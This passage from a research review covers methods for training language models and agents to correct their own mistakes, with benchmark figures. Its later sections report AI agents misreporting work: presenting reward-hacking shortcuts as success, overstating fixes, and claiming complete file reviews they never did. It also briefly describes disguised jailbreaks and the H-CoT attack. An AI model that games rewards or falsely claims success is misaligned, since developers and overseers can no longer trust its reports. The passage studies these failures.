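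This protection depends on the discount factor γ, which the researchers set to 0, so the first answer gets no credit for later rewards. With a positive γ, its credit would be r₁ plus γ times the reward for the second answer. A deliberate mistake followed by a guaranteed correction would then earn 11γ, and two right answers would earn 1 + γ, so the mistake would earn more whenever γ was above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried a γ of 0.8, but with α at 1. At those values two right answers still earn more (1.8 against 1.6), and the model collapsed into repeating itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would do if deliberate mistakes earned more than right answers.

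Both answers come from the same network, so training on the second could still affect the first indirectly. The results show little sign of this. On MATH, first-answer accuracy was 60.0 percent both with and without the bonus. On the programming test, it fell from 53.7 percent before training to 52.4 percent after, a difference of two programs.

### What SCoRe improved

For mathematics, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on MATH. For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The figures are again percentages of all problems.

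| Test and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, revising its answers lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Kumar and colleagues report the difference as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers.

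The trained model got 200 problems (40.0 percent) wrong at first and then corrected 29 of them, or 14.5 percent. The original model corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers, or 9.7 percent. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. After the trained model's second answer, 35.6 percent of the problems were wrong, and nearly all of these were errors it had reviewed and failed to fix.

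The results in programming were better. The trained model repaired 32 percent of its faulty programs, up from 17 percent, and most of its improvement came from these repairs. In one task, it had to count the even and odd digits of a number, and the task description gave −12 as an example. Its first program tried to read the minus sign as a digit, and its second removed the sign before counting. In one mathematics problem, the model first gave the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. On its second try, it worked with smaller numbers and got the right answer, 3.

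Removing parts of the method on MATH shows what each contributed:

| Version | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Trained to answer once | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| Imitation in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| First answers not from the current model | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

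The last row is the most direct evidence for on-policy training, since revision lost nearly all its benefit when the model practised on first answers that were not its own. Dropping the first stage, dropping the bonus or using imitation in the second stage each roughly halved the gain from revision. Imitation did the most damage of the three because it also lowered first-answer accuracy by 3.8 points.

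A fair test of revision also has to count the extra answers it generates. Ordinary training produced the most accurate single answers, at 61.8 percent. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate but required generating twice as many answers. Revision did better when the model could generate 32 answers. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

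Over ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off. Training the much smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, mainly improved its first answers. Their accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8 to 23.0 percent, and revision added one more percentage point.

In all these tests, each revision followed an instruction suggesting a possible error, so the results don't show whether the model would have reviewed its answer unprompted. The instruction also told the model to output only the final solution. If the shop's agent worked this way, the developer would receive a second patch with no explanation of what was wrong with the first.

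### Planted errors

Carmakers and robotics researchers have a way to teach recovery that takes less computation. A driving program trained only on good driving may drift towards the edge of its lane, a situation its training didn't cover. Its developers can shift the camera view in some training examples and teach the program to steer back. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested the same idea on three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

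The models learned to multiply four-digit numbers and to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, the researchers replaced between one and four correct steps with errors. For instance, a line might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, with an admission of the mistake on the next line and the right sum, 96,252, on the line after that. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

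The planted errors closely resembled real ones. The researchers collected 100 multiplication attempts containing errors from each model after ordinary training, and drew 10,000 planted errors for each. Between 95 and 99 percent of the real errors matched a planted error digit for digit. For the test, the researchers cut an attempt off just after its first error and let the model continue.

Gemma recognised 83 percent of planted errors in multiplication but only 20 percent of real ones. Qwen recognised 100 percent of planted multiplication errors and 78 percent of real ones, but it corrected 99 percent of the planted errors and only 40 percent of the real ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the error. The largest fall in recognition was Qwen's on Sudoku, from 94 percent of planted errors to 8 percent of real ones, though the researchers had measured how well planted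 errors matched real ones only for multiplication. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for Gemma.

A likely explanation is that a planted error usually replaces a step the model would have got right. When the model reads the wrong sum, its own calculation gives a different answer. A real error comes from the model's own faulty calculation, so checking it produces the same wrong result. The same written error can therefore be easy or hard for the model to detect, depending on whether it was planted. This would also explain why Tsui could remove much of a model's blind spot with a few thousand reasoning traces, since the test mostly measured inserted errors.

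The experiment supports one part of the case for on-policy training, that training on typical mistakes can't replace training on mistakes in the places where the model makes them. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have worked better, because Wu and colleagues didn't run it. The "real" errors also came from a sister model trained without planted errors, so they were not exactly the tested model's own. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may lack a general ability to check their work that larger models have, and a larger model might learn more from the same examples. But SCoRe's results on Gemini agree with this experiment, which makes it less likely that the mismatch is only a weakness of small models.

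### Rewarding the check as well as the answer

SCoRe rewards answers but does not score how the model checks them. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution. The model solves the problem again if it marks its solution incorrect, and stops once it marks a solution correct.

Training begins with about 3,000 to 4,600 examples, depending on the model. Each example contains up to three of the model's own failed solutions, with a verification after each that identifies the failure, and ends with a correct solution. The model learns to imitate the verifications and the correct solution but not the failed ones. Ma and colleagues found that models asked to verify an answer usually solve the problem again, which risks repeating the mistake. They therefore also collected verifications that check the answer without solving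 the problem from scratch.

Reinforcement learning follows, in one of two forms. The outcome-based form gives the whole attempt +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other form scores every part:

- a solution earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong;
- a verification earns +1 if its verdict matches the truth and −1 if it does not.

The model is rewarded for correctly judging its own answer wrong, even if it never finds the right one. This is closer to what an overseer wants than a reward for the final result alone. For fairness, the algorithm compares each part of a response with others that had the same history (for example, one failed solution and one accurate verdict). Ma and colleagues report that scoring every part improved the accuracy of the intermediate steps most, while outcome rewards gave more consistent gains in stronger models.

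Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51.0 to 81.6 percent after training in self-correction. That gain alone shows little about self-correction, because it combines better first solutions with better repairs. The same model solved only seven fewer problems (80.2 percent) when trained instead to imitate a similar number of long solutions by a larger reasoning model.

### Correcting single steps

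Newer work tries to correct an error as soon as it occurs, before the model builds on it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains in two stages. The first teaches the model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the model sees a wrong step and two ways to continue. Continuation A points out the mistake and gives the right step, and continuation B carries on from the mistake. The training minimises

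loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of A − change in log-probability of B])

The changes are relative to a frozen copy of the model, β sets how strongly differences count, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A becomes more likely compared with B. In one variant, GPT-4o adds an explanation of the error to A.

The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, but the models make no attempts of their own during training. All seven models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the same 8,416 examples, so many of the errors in them were probably not ones the models would have made.

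Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first stage's method alone raised accuracy by about 0.90 and 0.31 points, so learning to correct steps added about 0.2 and 0.4. With GPT-4o's explanations, learning to correct steps added about half a point on each.

The paper also compared the method with S2R on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column shows the percentage of its wrong steps that each model flagged.

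| Training | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | Wrong steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 86.2 | – |
| S2R | 48.7 | 84.4 | 54.6 |
| Step-level | 51.0 | 86.7 | 33.2 |
| Step-level, with explanations | 51.7 | 87.1 | 35.9 |

S2R made this model slightly less accurate, but the S2R version flagged the most errors. A developer who wanted correct answers would choose the last model, while one who planned to check the flagged steps might prefer the S2R version. The choice would also depend on how often each model flags correct steps, which the paper doesn't report.

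One example suggests that errors are easiest to notice when they produce an impossible answer. In the problem, someone counted 48 people at a concert, which was 20 percent too many. The step-level model took 20 percent off 48 and got 38.4. It rejected that answer because a crowd can't include a fraction of a person, then went back to its equation and found the right answer, 40. If the count had been 60, the same mistake would have given 48 instead of 50, and 48 would have looked plausible.

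### Better repairs or better first answers

In *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend GRPO with a method called TAPO, which builds corrections from the model's failures during reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. If at least two are right and at least four are wrong, it receives up to four of the wrong attempts, each paired with a right one. For each pair, the model finds the first serious mistake in the wrong attempt, copies the attempt through that mistake, adds a phrase that marks a change of mind, and continues to the right answer.

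TAPO then trains the model on these rewritten attempts too. It scores them in a separate group because so many are correct that they would raise the average score and make the ordinary failures look worse than they were. It also gives less weight to words the model was unlikely to write on its own.

The researchers first taught Qwen3-8B to write such corrections and then compared TAPO with ordinary GRPO on three mathematics competitions. For the last two measures in the table, another language model judged the reasoning, only on problems that both versions sometimes solved.

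| Measure (%) | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GRPO | 52.9 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| | TAPO | 62.5 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| Right answers reached without reflection | GRPO | 34.0 | 22.1 | 28.0 |
| | TAPO | 47.5 | 38.0 | 50.4 |
| Attempted corrections that succeeded | GRPO | 52.0 | 51.5 | 33.8 |
| | TAPO | 63.4 | 56.3 | 36.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that TAPO improves both first-pass reasoning and correction, and that first-pass reasoning improves more. However, they measure first-pass reasoning by the share of right answers that involved no reflection, not by first-attempt accuracy, and this share can rise simply because the model reflects less. On AIME 2025, it rose by 16 points while accuracy stayed the same, so direct answers may mostly have replaced answers that the model would previously have reached after checking.

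TAPO's benefit also depended on first training the model to write corrections. Without that training, TAPO beat GRPO by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.8 and 2.3 points lower on the other two competitions. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so results from one year may not carry over to another.

Imitation failed again here, even though the corrections started from the model's own errors. In a shorter experiment, training the prepared model to copy the corrections lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 31.7 to 30.6 percent. GRPO alone raised it to 41.5 percent, and TAPO raised it to 46.7 percent. TAPO includes all of GRPO's training, so the 5.2-point difference between them is the fair measure of what the corrections added. On HMMT 2025, the difference was only 0.6 points.

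SCoRe allows a cleaner comparison because it records both the first answer and the revised one. On MATH, training raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash's first answers by 7.4 points, while the share of problems where it corrected a wrong first answer rose by 1.2 points. On HumanEval, first answers got slightly worse, but the share it corrected rose by 7.3 points. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to correct its answers, but in mathematics most of the benefit has come from better first answers and fewer correct answers changed to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which mostly confirmed their earlier answers when they reflected on them.

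Better first answers leave an overseer fewer mistakes to find but don't help find those that remain. The overseer can't fully rely on visible corrections either. Under TAPO's measure, a correction succeeds only if the model locates the error, explains it accurately and ends with the right answer. On HMMT 2025, 63 percent of the trained model's attempted corrections failed by this measure.

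## Training agents to recover in the middle of a task

A model that revises a mathematics answer can write a new one, because its first answer changed nothing outside the conversation. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, the customer's balance changes and every page the agent opens afterwards reflects the mistake. But unlike the mathematics model, the agent gets a response from the environment after each action, which may show that something has gone wrong.

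Mistakes also add up over a long task. An agent that makes the right choice 95 percent of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake in only 36 percent of attempts. If it could repair half its mistakes before they did any harm, 60 percent of attempts would end without an unrepaired mistake. Small models learned little from planted errors about correcting their own, so most researchers who train agents to recover start from attempts that the agent got wrong.

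### Joining a failed attempt to a successful one

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, had Llama-3.1-8B produce its own examples of recovery. It worked in WebShop and two other text environments, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). These environments give a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end of an attempt. The researchers used tree search to collect many attempts at each task, but the finished agent acts without it. They built each training example in four steps:

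1. The search finds a bad attempt, with a reward below 0.2, and a good attempt that begins with the same actions.
2. The agent rereads the bad attempt and, as Wei and colleagues describe, labels each action good, bad or uncertain. The program cuts the attempt after the first bad action.
3. The program adds one of ten handwritten remarks that acknowledge a mistake, and then attaches the rest of the good attempt.
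4. The model learns to write the remark and the good actions. It reads the bad actions as context but does not learn to produce them.

The cut comes at the first mistake the agent can recognise, which may not be the first it made. Yuan and colleagues repeated the process three times with the improved agent, raising the reward they required of a good attempt from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 1. After two rounds, the agent placed its first mistake between 2.6 and 4.7 actions into the bad part of an attempt, depending on the environment, compared with 8.3 to 11.8 before training. They take this as a sign that the agent notices errors sooner. However, the measure doesn't check whether the blamed action was wrong, so an agent that always blamed the first action would score even better.

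A separate test measured recovery more directly. The researchers took attempts in which the original Llama model had scored 0, cut each one at a random step, and had other agents continue from there. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the three environments. The ETO method trains on contrasting pairs of good and bad attempts.

| Agent | Whole tasks | Continuing failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
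| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 20.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama, ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama, correction only at the end of the bad attempt | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama, Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

The ETO agent came within 6 points of Agent-R on whole tasks, but it recovered from almost none of the failed attempts in ScienceWorld and none in TextCraft. An overseer who saw only its success rate on whole tasks would not know that it could rarely recover from mistakes. The test is limited because the failed attempts came from the untrained model, so they don't contain the mistakes a trained agent would make. The attempts are also cut at a random point, sometimes before any serious mistake, which leaves nothing to repair.

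The joined examples also misrepresent the effects of mistakes, because the good actions come from a run in which the bad ones never happened. If the agent used up its only plank on the wrong item in TextCraft, the joined record could still show it using that plank a few lines later. An agent that learns from such records may carry on as though its mistake had no effect. Cutting the bad attempt short reduces this problem, because the agent has done less damage by then, but doesn't remove it.

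A stronger model can avoid this inconsistency by intervening while the task is running. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on half of a set of expert attempts. They then let it work on the remaining tasks while a much larger model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, judged every action. In one example, the agent had to buy a beige bath brush but selected green. The larger model wrote a reflection in the first person, as if the agent had noticed the problem, and selected beige. The wrong choice had already been made, so the environment responded to the correction as it would in real use.

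The researchers kept 708 such attempts that ended in success, and trained the original model again on these and the first half of the expert attempts. To keep it from copying the mistakes, they used *partial masking*:

loss = −Σ δᵢ log π(thought and action at step i)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the text at that step, given everything before it, and δᵢ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. Selecting green therefore adds nothing to the loss, while the reflection and the selection of beige both add to it. The resulting agent did better overall than one trained on all the expert attempts, although it was trained on fewer examples. It still depended on a larger model to find the errors in its training data. That model could also be mistaken, so Chen and colleagues discarded attempts with many wrong steps.

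### Learning from failed tool calls

Real agents also run into problems they did not cause, such as a server that doesn't respond. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to handle such problems. They first ran agents on nine existing benchmarks and collected 24,510 error messages from tools, which they sorted into eight families. Unavailable servers made up 33.6 percent, permission problems 17.9 percent and timeouts 14.7 percent. The right response differs between families. Retrying may help when a server is down, but is pointless when the agent lacks permission.

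The researchers then built 557 simulated services, each with its own database, and replaced one tool result in five with an error. Nine models of very different sizes attempted the same tasks. For each service, an analysing model compared successful and failed attempts, located the first mistake in each failure, and wrote short recovery rules, 1,170 in all. One rule for a hotel service is to treat a new payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

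Suppose an agent asks whether a room is free, gets a timeout, and books the room anyway. Dong and colleagues would turn this failure into three kinds of training data:

- *Self-reflection*: a program restores the service to the moment before the wrong turn and shows the agent the rule about checking availability. The agent continues from there.
- *Skill recovery*: the agent starts the whole task again with the rule in view, in case its plan was wrong from the beginning.
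- *User-centric reflection*: a simulated user objects, for example by asking whether the room is still free, and the agent responds.

An automatic check keeps only the continuations that complete the task. The program then deletes the rule from the stored example, so the agent learns to follow the rule without being given it. The user's message stays in the example because a real user could send a similar one. Some simulated users deliberately give bad advice so that the agent does not learn to obey every correction.

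The service is restored to its state before the wrong turn, so its database contains none of the damage. The agent practises choosing better after a timeout, but not cancelling a room it has already booked. It can encounter that problem only in the final stage, reinforcement learning, where the effects of its own actions persist. In that stage, it makes eight attempts at each task, two of them with injected noise, and the algorithm compares all eight as GRPO does.

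This stage also uses the rules in a second way, called *on-policy distillation*. The model scores each word of its own attempt twice, with and without the relevant rule in its input, and training raises the probability of the word in proportion to

weight = σ(β × [log-probability with the rule − log-probability without it])

where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1 and β sets how sharply the weight responds. With β at 1, a word that becomes three times as likely when the model sees the rule gets a weight of 0.75, and a word that becomes a third as likely gets 0.25. Because the weight is never negative, this term slightly encourages even the words that the rule counts against. Any push away from them has to come from the ordinary reward.

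The table shows average scores on five ordinary tool-use benchmarks and on AgentNoiseBench, which disturbs tool results and users' messages in ways that Dong and colleagues did not use in training. The most useful comparison is with EnvScaler, because Agent-Reflex's reinforcement learning tasks came from it.

| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 40.2 | 12.3 |
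| Agent-R, reproduced on Qwen3-8B | 40.1 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| NoisyAgent-8B | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Agent-Reflex-8B | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 55.8 |

Agent-Reflex is clearly better than the other small models, but its performance still drops sharply with noise. On customer-service tasks it scored 62.1 without noise and 38.4 when tool results were unreliable, partly because the noisy test is stricter and gives no credit when an agent goes off course and reaches the right answer by luck. GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, handled noise far better than any of the small models. Agent-R's recovery training did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance here. Dong and colleagues had to rebuild that method, so either the reproduction was poor or skills from shopping and crafting games don't transfer to these tools.

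Removing one component at a time shows which parts of the training mattered. The figures are average scores under noise on customer-service tasks and on delivery, shopping and travel tasks.

| Version | Customer service | Delivery, shopping and travel |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-Reflex | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| No self-reflection data | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| No skill-recovery data | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| No user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
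| No distillation | 43.7 | 9.5 |

Practice at continuing from the point of failure helped most, and user corrections helped least. But no single component accounts for much of the rise from 20.2 to 45.9 in customer service. The training data also included many ordinary successes, and the researchers never removed all three kinds of recovery data together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning to recover.

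### Recovery instructions at run time

An earlier paper, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), reported much higher recovery rates. The researchers injected tool failures into recorded attempts and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 training examples. Their agent also has a list of at least 55 typical failures, each with a recommended response. When a tool fails, a program finds the most similar failure on the list and gives the agent the matching response. Agent-Reflex has no such list when deployed. The table shows the percentage of tool failures from which each model recovered.

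| Model | Untrained | PALADIN | PALADIN without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 79.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 89.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 94.7 | 73.3 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 96.1 | 81.2 |

Between 15 and 31 percentage points of each recovery rate depend on the list. A Gemma agent that lacked PALADIN's training but could consult recovery instructions 70 percent of the time also recovered from 76.3 percent of failures. Much of the apparently learned ability to recover is therefore an ability to follow good instructions when they are available. That may be adequate for a developer, and a person can inspect and extend a written list.

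PALADIN also made agents less likely to treat a failed call as if it had worked. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B did this after 82 percent of failures, and the trained version did it after 19 percent. These percentages call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools in the test, and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected responses. An agent that had learned GPT-5's preferred way of recovering would naturally do well. By contrast, Agent-Reflex was tested on benchmarks that other researchers had built, and in its customer-service tasks the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

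### Returning from unsafe reasoning

The same idea can help a model that has started reasoning towards a harmful answer. Attackers often disguise a dangerous request as fiction or research, and a reasoning model that accepts the disguise may begin planning how to help. In *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate guard model reads this reasoning as the model produces it and labels each point safe or unsafe. If two consecutive labels are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the part up to there.

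Training then restarts from these stored beginnings. The model has to continue from its own half-finished plan without being told that anything is wrong. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe. If the request is harmless, the answer must also not be a refusal. The program discards the oldest beginnings as new ones arrive, so the model keeps practising on mistakes like its current ones.

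The researchers trained three models on 3,000 requests, half of them harmful. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak that each model answered safely, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from XSTest that it answered. "Ordinary training" is the same kind of reinforcement learning without the restarts.

| Model | Safe, untrained | Safe, ordinary training | Safe, Self-ReSET | Harmless answered, untrained | Harmless answered, Self-ReSET |
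|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 95.1 | 98.8 | 96.4 |

The models lost very little helpfulness. Only Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose, by 2.4 points, and mathematics scores stayed level or rose slightly. By comparison, STAR-1, which trains models to imitate examples of safe reasoning, cut the first model's rate of answering harmless requests to 73.6 percent. Restarting did not help on undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, where the same model gave safe answers 85.1 percent of the time with Self-ReSET and 86.1 percent with ordinary training.

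Self-ReSET was less effective when the danger was hard to see. In one attack, H-CoT, the harmful purpose enters the reasoning gradually, and each step understates how serious the request is. With Self-ReSET, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers in 23.5 and 37 percent of these cases, up from 0, while no other method exceeded 10.5 percent. Most of the attacks still succeeded. The method also applies only to what a model writes before its answer. If an agent had already sent an email as part of a harmful plan, correcting its reasoning would not undo that.

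### Avoiding mistakes and repairing them

Some researchers want to train agents on fewer errors, because outcome-based rewards also reinforce the mistakes in successful attempts. In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) remove these mistakes from the record of an attempt before training on it. Their models solve problems by writing and running Python code. If the code crashes, the model gets up to three more tries. When one works, the program replaces the failed code with the working code, so the model appears to have got it right the first time.

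The program also has to make the surrounding reasoning match the working code. If the failed and working code are at least 50 percent similar, the program keeps the original reasoning, because the error was probably a slip. Otherwise it replaces the reasoning as well. It then recalculates how likely the model would have been to write the working code if it had not seen the error message, because training requires probabilities that match the cleaned record.

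Qwen3-4B trained in this way solved 72.7 percent of problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 67.1 percent in AIME 2025, compared with 66.7 and 59.4 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of that lead arose because the program was still replacing failed code during the test. Without those replacements, the AIME 2025 score fell to 64.6 percent. Ordinary training also did better with smaller updates, reaching 63.3 percent on AIME 2025. The fairest comparison therefore leaves a lead of about one percentage point on AIME 2025 and about five on AIME 2024.

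An agent that trains only on cleaned records never practises recovery. Xu and colleagues evidently worried about this, because with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, they left 30 percent of the attempts uncleaned to preserve its ability to debug. Its accuracy still rose on three of four benchmarks and stayed level on the fourth. These scores combine avoiding errors with repairing them, so we can't tell from them whether 30 percent was enough, or whether the model would have lost the ability if all the attempts had been cleaned.

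Yuan and colleagues' results are better evidence that an agent can learn to avoid mistakes without learning to repair them. Training on flawless attempts, even those produced by the stronger GPT-4o, left Llama almost unable to rescue a failed attempt in ScienceWorld or TextCraft. However, Agent-R improved both abilities by mixing successful attempts with repaired ones, so learning to repair mistakes need not make an agent more prone to them. Partial masking also helps because the model can learn from a repair without learning to make the original mistake.

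The difference between avoiding mistakes and repairing them matters most when conditions change. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 40 percent of tasks and repairs three quarters of them, while another makes one in 10 percent of tasks and repairs none. Both fail at 10 percent of tasks. Then the shop changes its software, and each agent makes a mistake in a further 20 percent of tasks. If the first agent repairs the new mistakes as well as it did the old ones, it fails at 15 percent of tasks, while the second fails at 30 percent. A developer who compared only their success rates before the change would have had no reason to prefer either.

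### Announced and silent errors

A crash, a timeout or a refused login is an *announced* error. The environment returns a message that names the problem, so the agent only has to choose a sensible response. A *silent* error leaves everything looking normal. When the agent selected a green brush for a customer who wanted beige, the page offered a button to buy it, just as it would have for the right colour. Almost all the recoveries in PALADIN's test are from announced errors. CLEANER replaces only code that crashes, so code that runs but computes the wrong thing stays in the record.

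An error message doesn't always show whether the action took effect. If a request to refund a customer times out, for example, the refund may already have gone through, and an agent that simply tries again may pay twice. Such an agent could have a high recovery rate in a simulation that counts only completed tasks and still cost a real shop money. Dong and colleagues advise checking whether anything has changed before retrying after a timeout.

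Agent-Reflex provides the best evidence on whether the ability carries over to unannounced failures. All the failures that Dong and colleagues injected during training were announced, but some in the noisy benchmark were not, such as tool results that looked normal but were misleading or incomplete. They compared Agent-Reflex with EnvScaler and untrained Qwen3-8B. On misleading results, Agent-Reflex scored 39 percent above the three models' average, its largest lead on any tool problem. On incomplete results, it scored only 9 percent above the average, compared with 23 to 35 percent for failures with an error code. Its lead over each of the other models was statistically significant on both kinds of results, so the training probably taught it to examine normal-looking results more carefully.

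The agent may have learned this more from the recovery rules than from the injected failures. Many of the rules concern silent mistakes, such as acting on the wrong record because its name looked similar, and they tell the agent to reread a record after changing it. Rereading catches a change that did not take effect or that affected the wrong customer, but not one that the agent made as intended after misunderstanding the request.

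Prompting an agent to criticise itself is even less likely to reveal a misunderstanding. Dong and colleagues point out that when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, nothing in the agent's input contradicts its plan, so its criticism tends to repeat the plan. On the longest tasks they tested, a model scored 11.4 on its own, but 6.8 and 7.3 with two methods that rely on written reflections or past lessons without further training.

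Recovery from tool errors is therefore good evidence that an agent will respond sensibly once it has noticed a problem, but weak evidence that it will notice one. To measure whether it notices, a developer would need tasks in which the wrong action produces a normal response and the agent can detect the mistake only by checking the action against the original request. The discount code is such a task, because deleting the expiry check produces no error message, so even an agent that recovers from nine out of ten failed tool calls would see no failed call to prompt a correction.

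## Whether trained agents admit their failures

An agent that finds out its patch doesn't work can still tell the developer that it works. Recognising a failure, repairing it and reporting it are separate abilities, and finishing a task takes only the first two. If the shop's agent can't repair the discount code, the developer can take over if the agent admits it, but the shop may keep accepting expired discounts for weeks if the agent claims success.

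Agents sometimes have information about a failure that they don't report. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 681 runs, two judges agreed that the agent had engaged in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. In 291 of these runs (42.7 percent), the agent identified the shortcut in its text but presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Some agents may have thought the shortcut was allowed, so these may not all be cases of concealment.

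Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found clearer evidence in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward that led it to call unprovable statements provable. A probe they had fitted to the model's activations before this training could still read the right verdict afterwards, although the model no longer gave it.

### False claims of success

Misleading reports are common in ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from the SWE-chat sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69 percent had overstated success. In one case, an agent changed a set-up routine and reported that the missing database tables would now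 exist. But the routine skipped every command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors.

That agent may well have believed its report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested claims that an agent could have checked against its own record. They asked 12 models to review every file in a folder and report how they had done it. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The table shows their reports from those runs, for four of the models and for all 12 combined.

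| Model | Admitted the gap (%) | Didn't mention it (%) | Claimed a complete review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Grok-4.6 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| All 12 models | 20 | 28 | 53 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77 percent), but their readers would know to look further. The researchers designed the folders to require thorough work, so the rates may be lower on simpler tasks. The tests also don't include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

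Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with them. A developer can usually believe an agent that admits a failure, but many failures go unadmitted.

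### What a task reward leaves open

A reward for passing tests scores a failed attempt 0 whether or not the agent admits the failure. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that such training could produce false claims. The grader may be unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing summary. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report, so training never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

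*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a model's existing habit of admitting failure when the reward does not depend on it. The main task is Countdown, a number game in which the model must use each of four numbers once to reach a target. With 3, 5, 18 and 19 and a target of 10, one solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).

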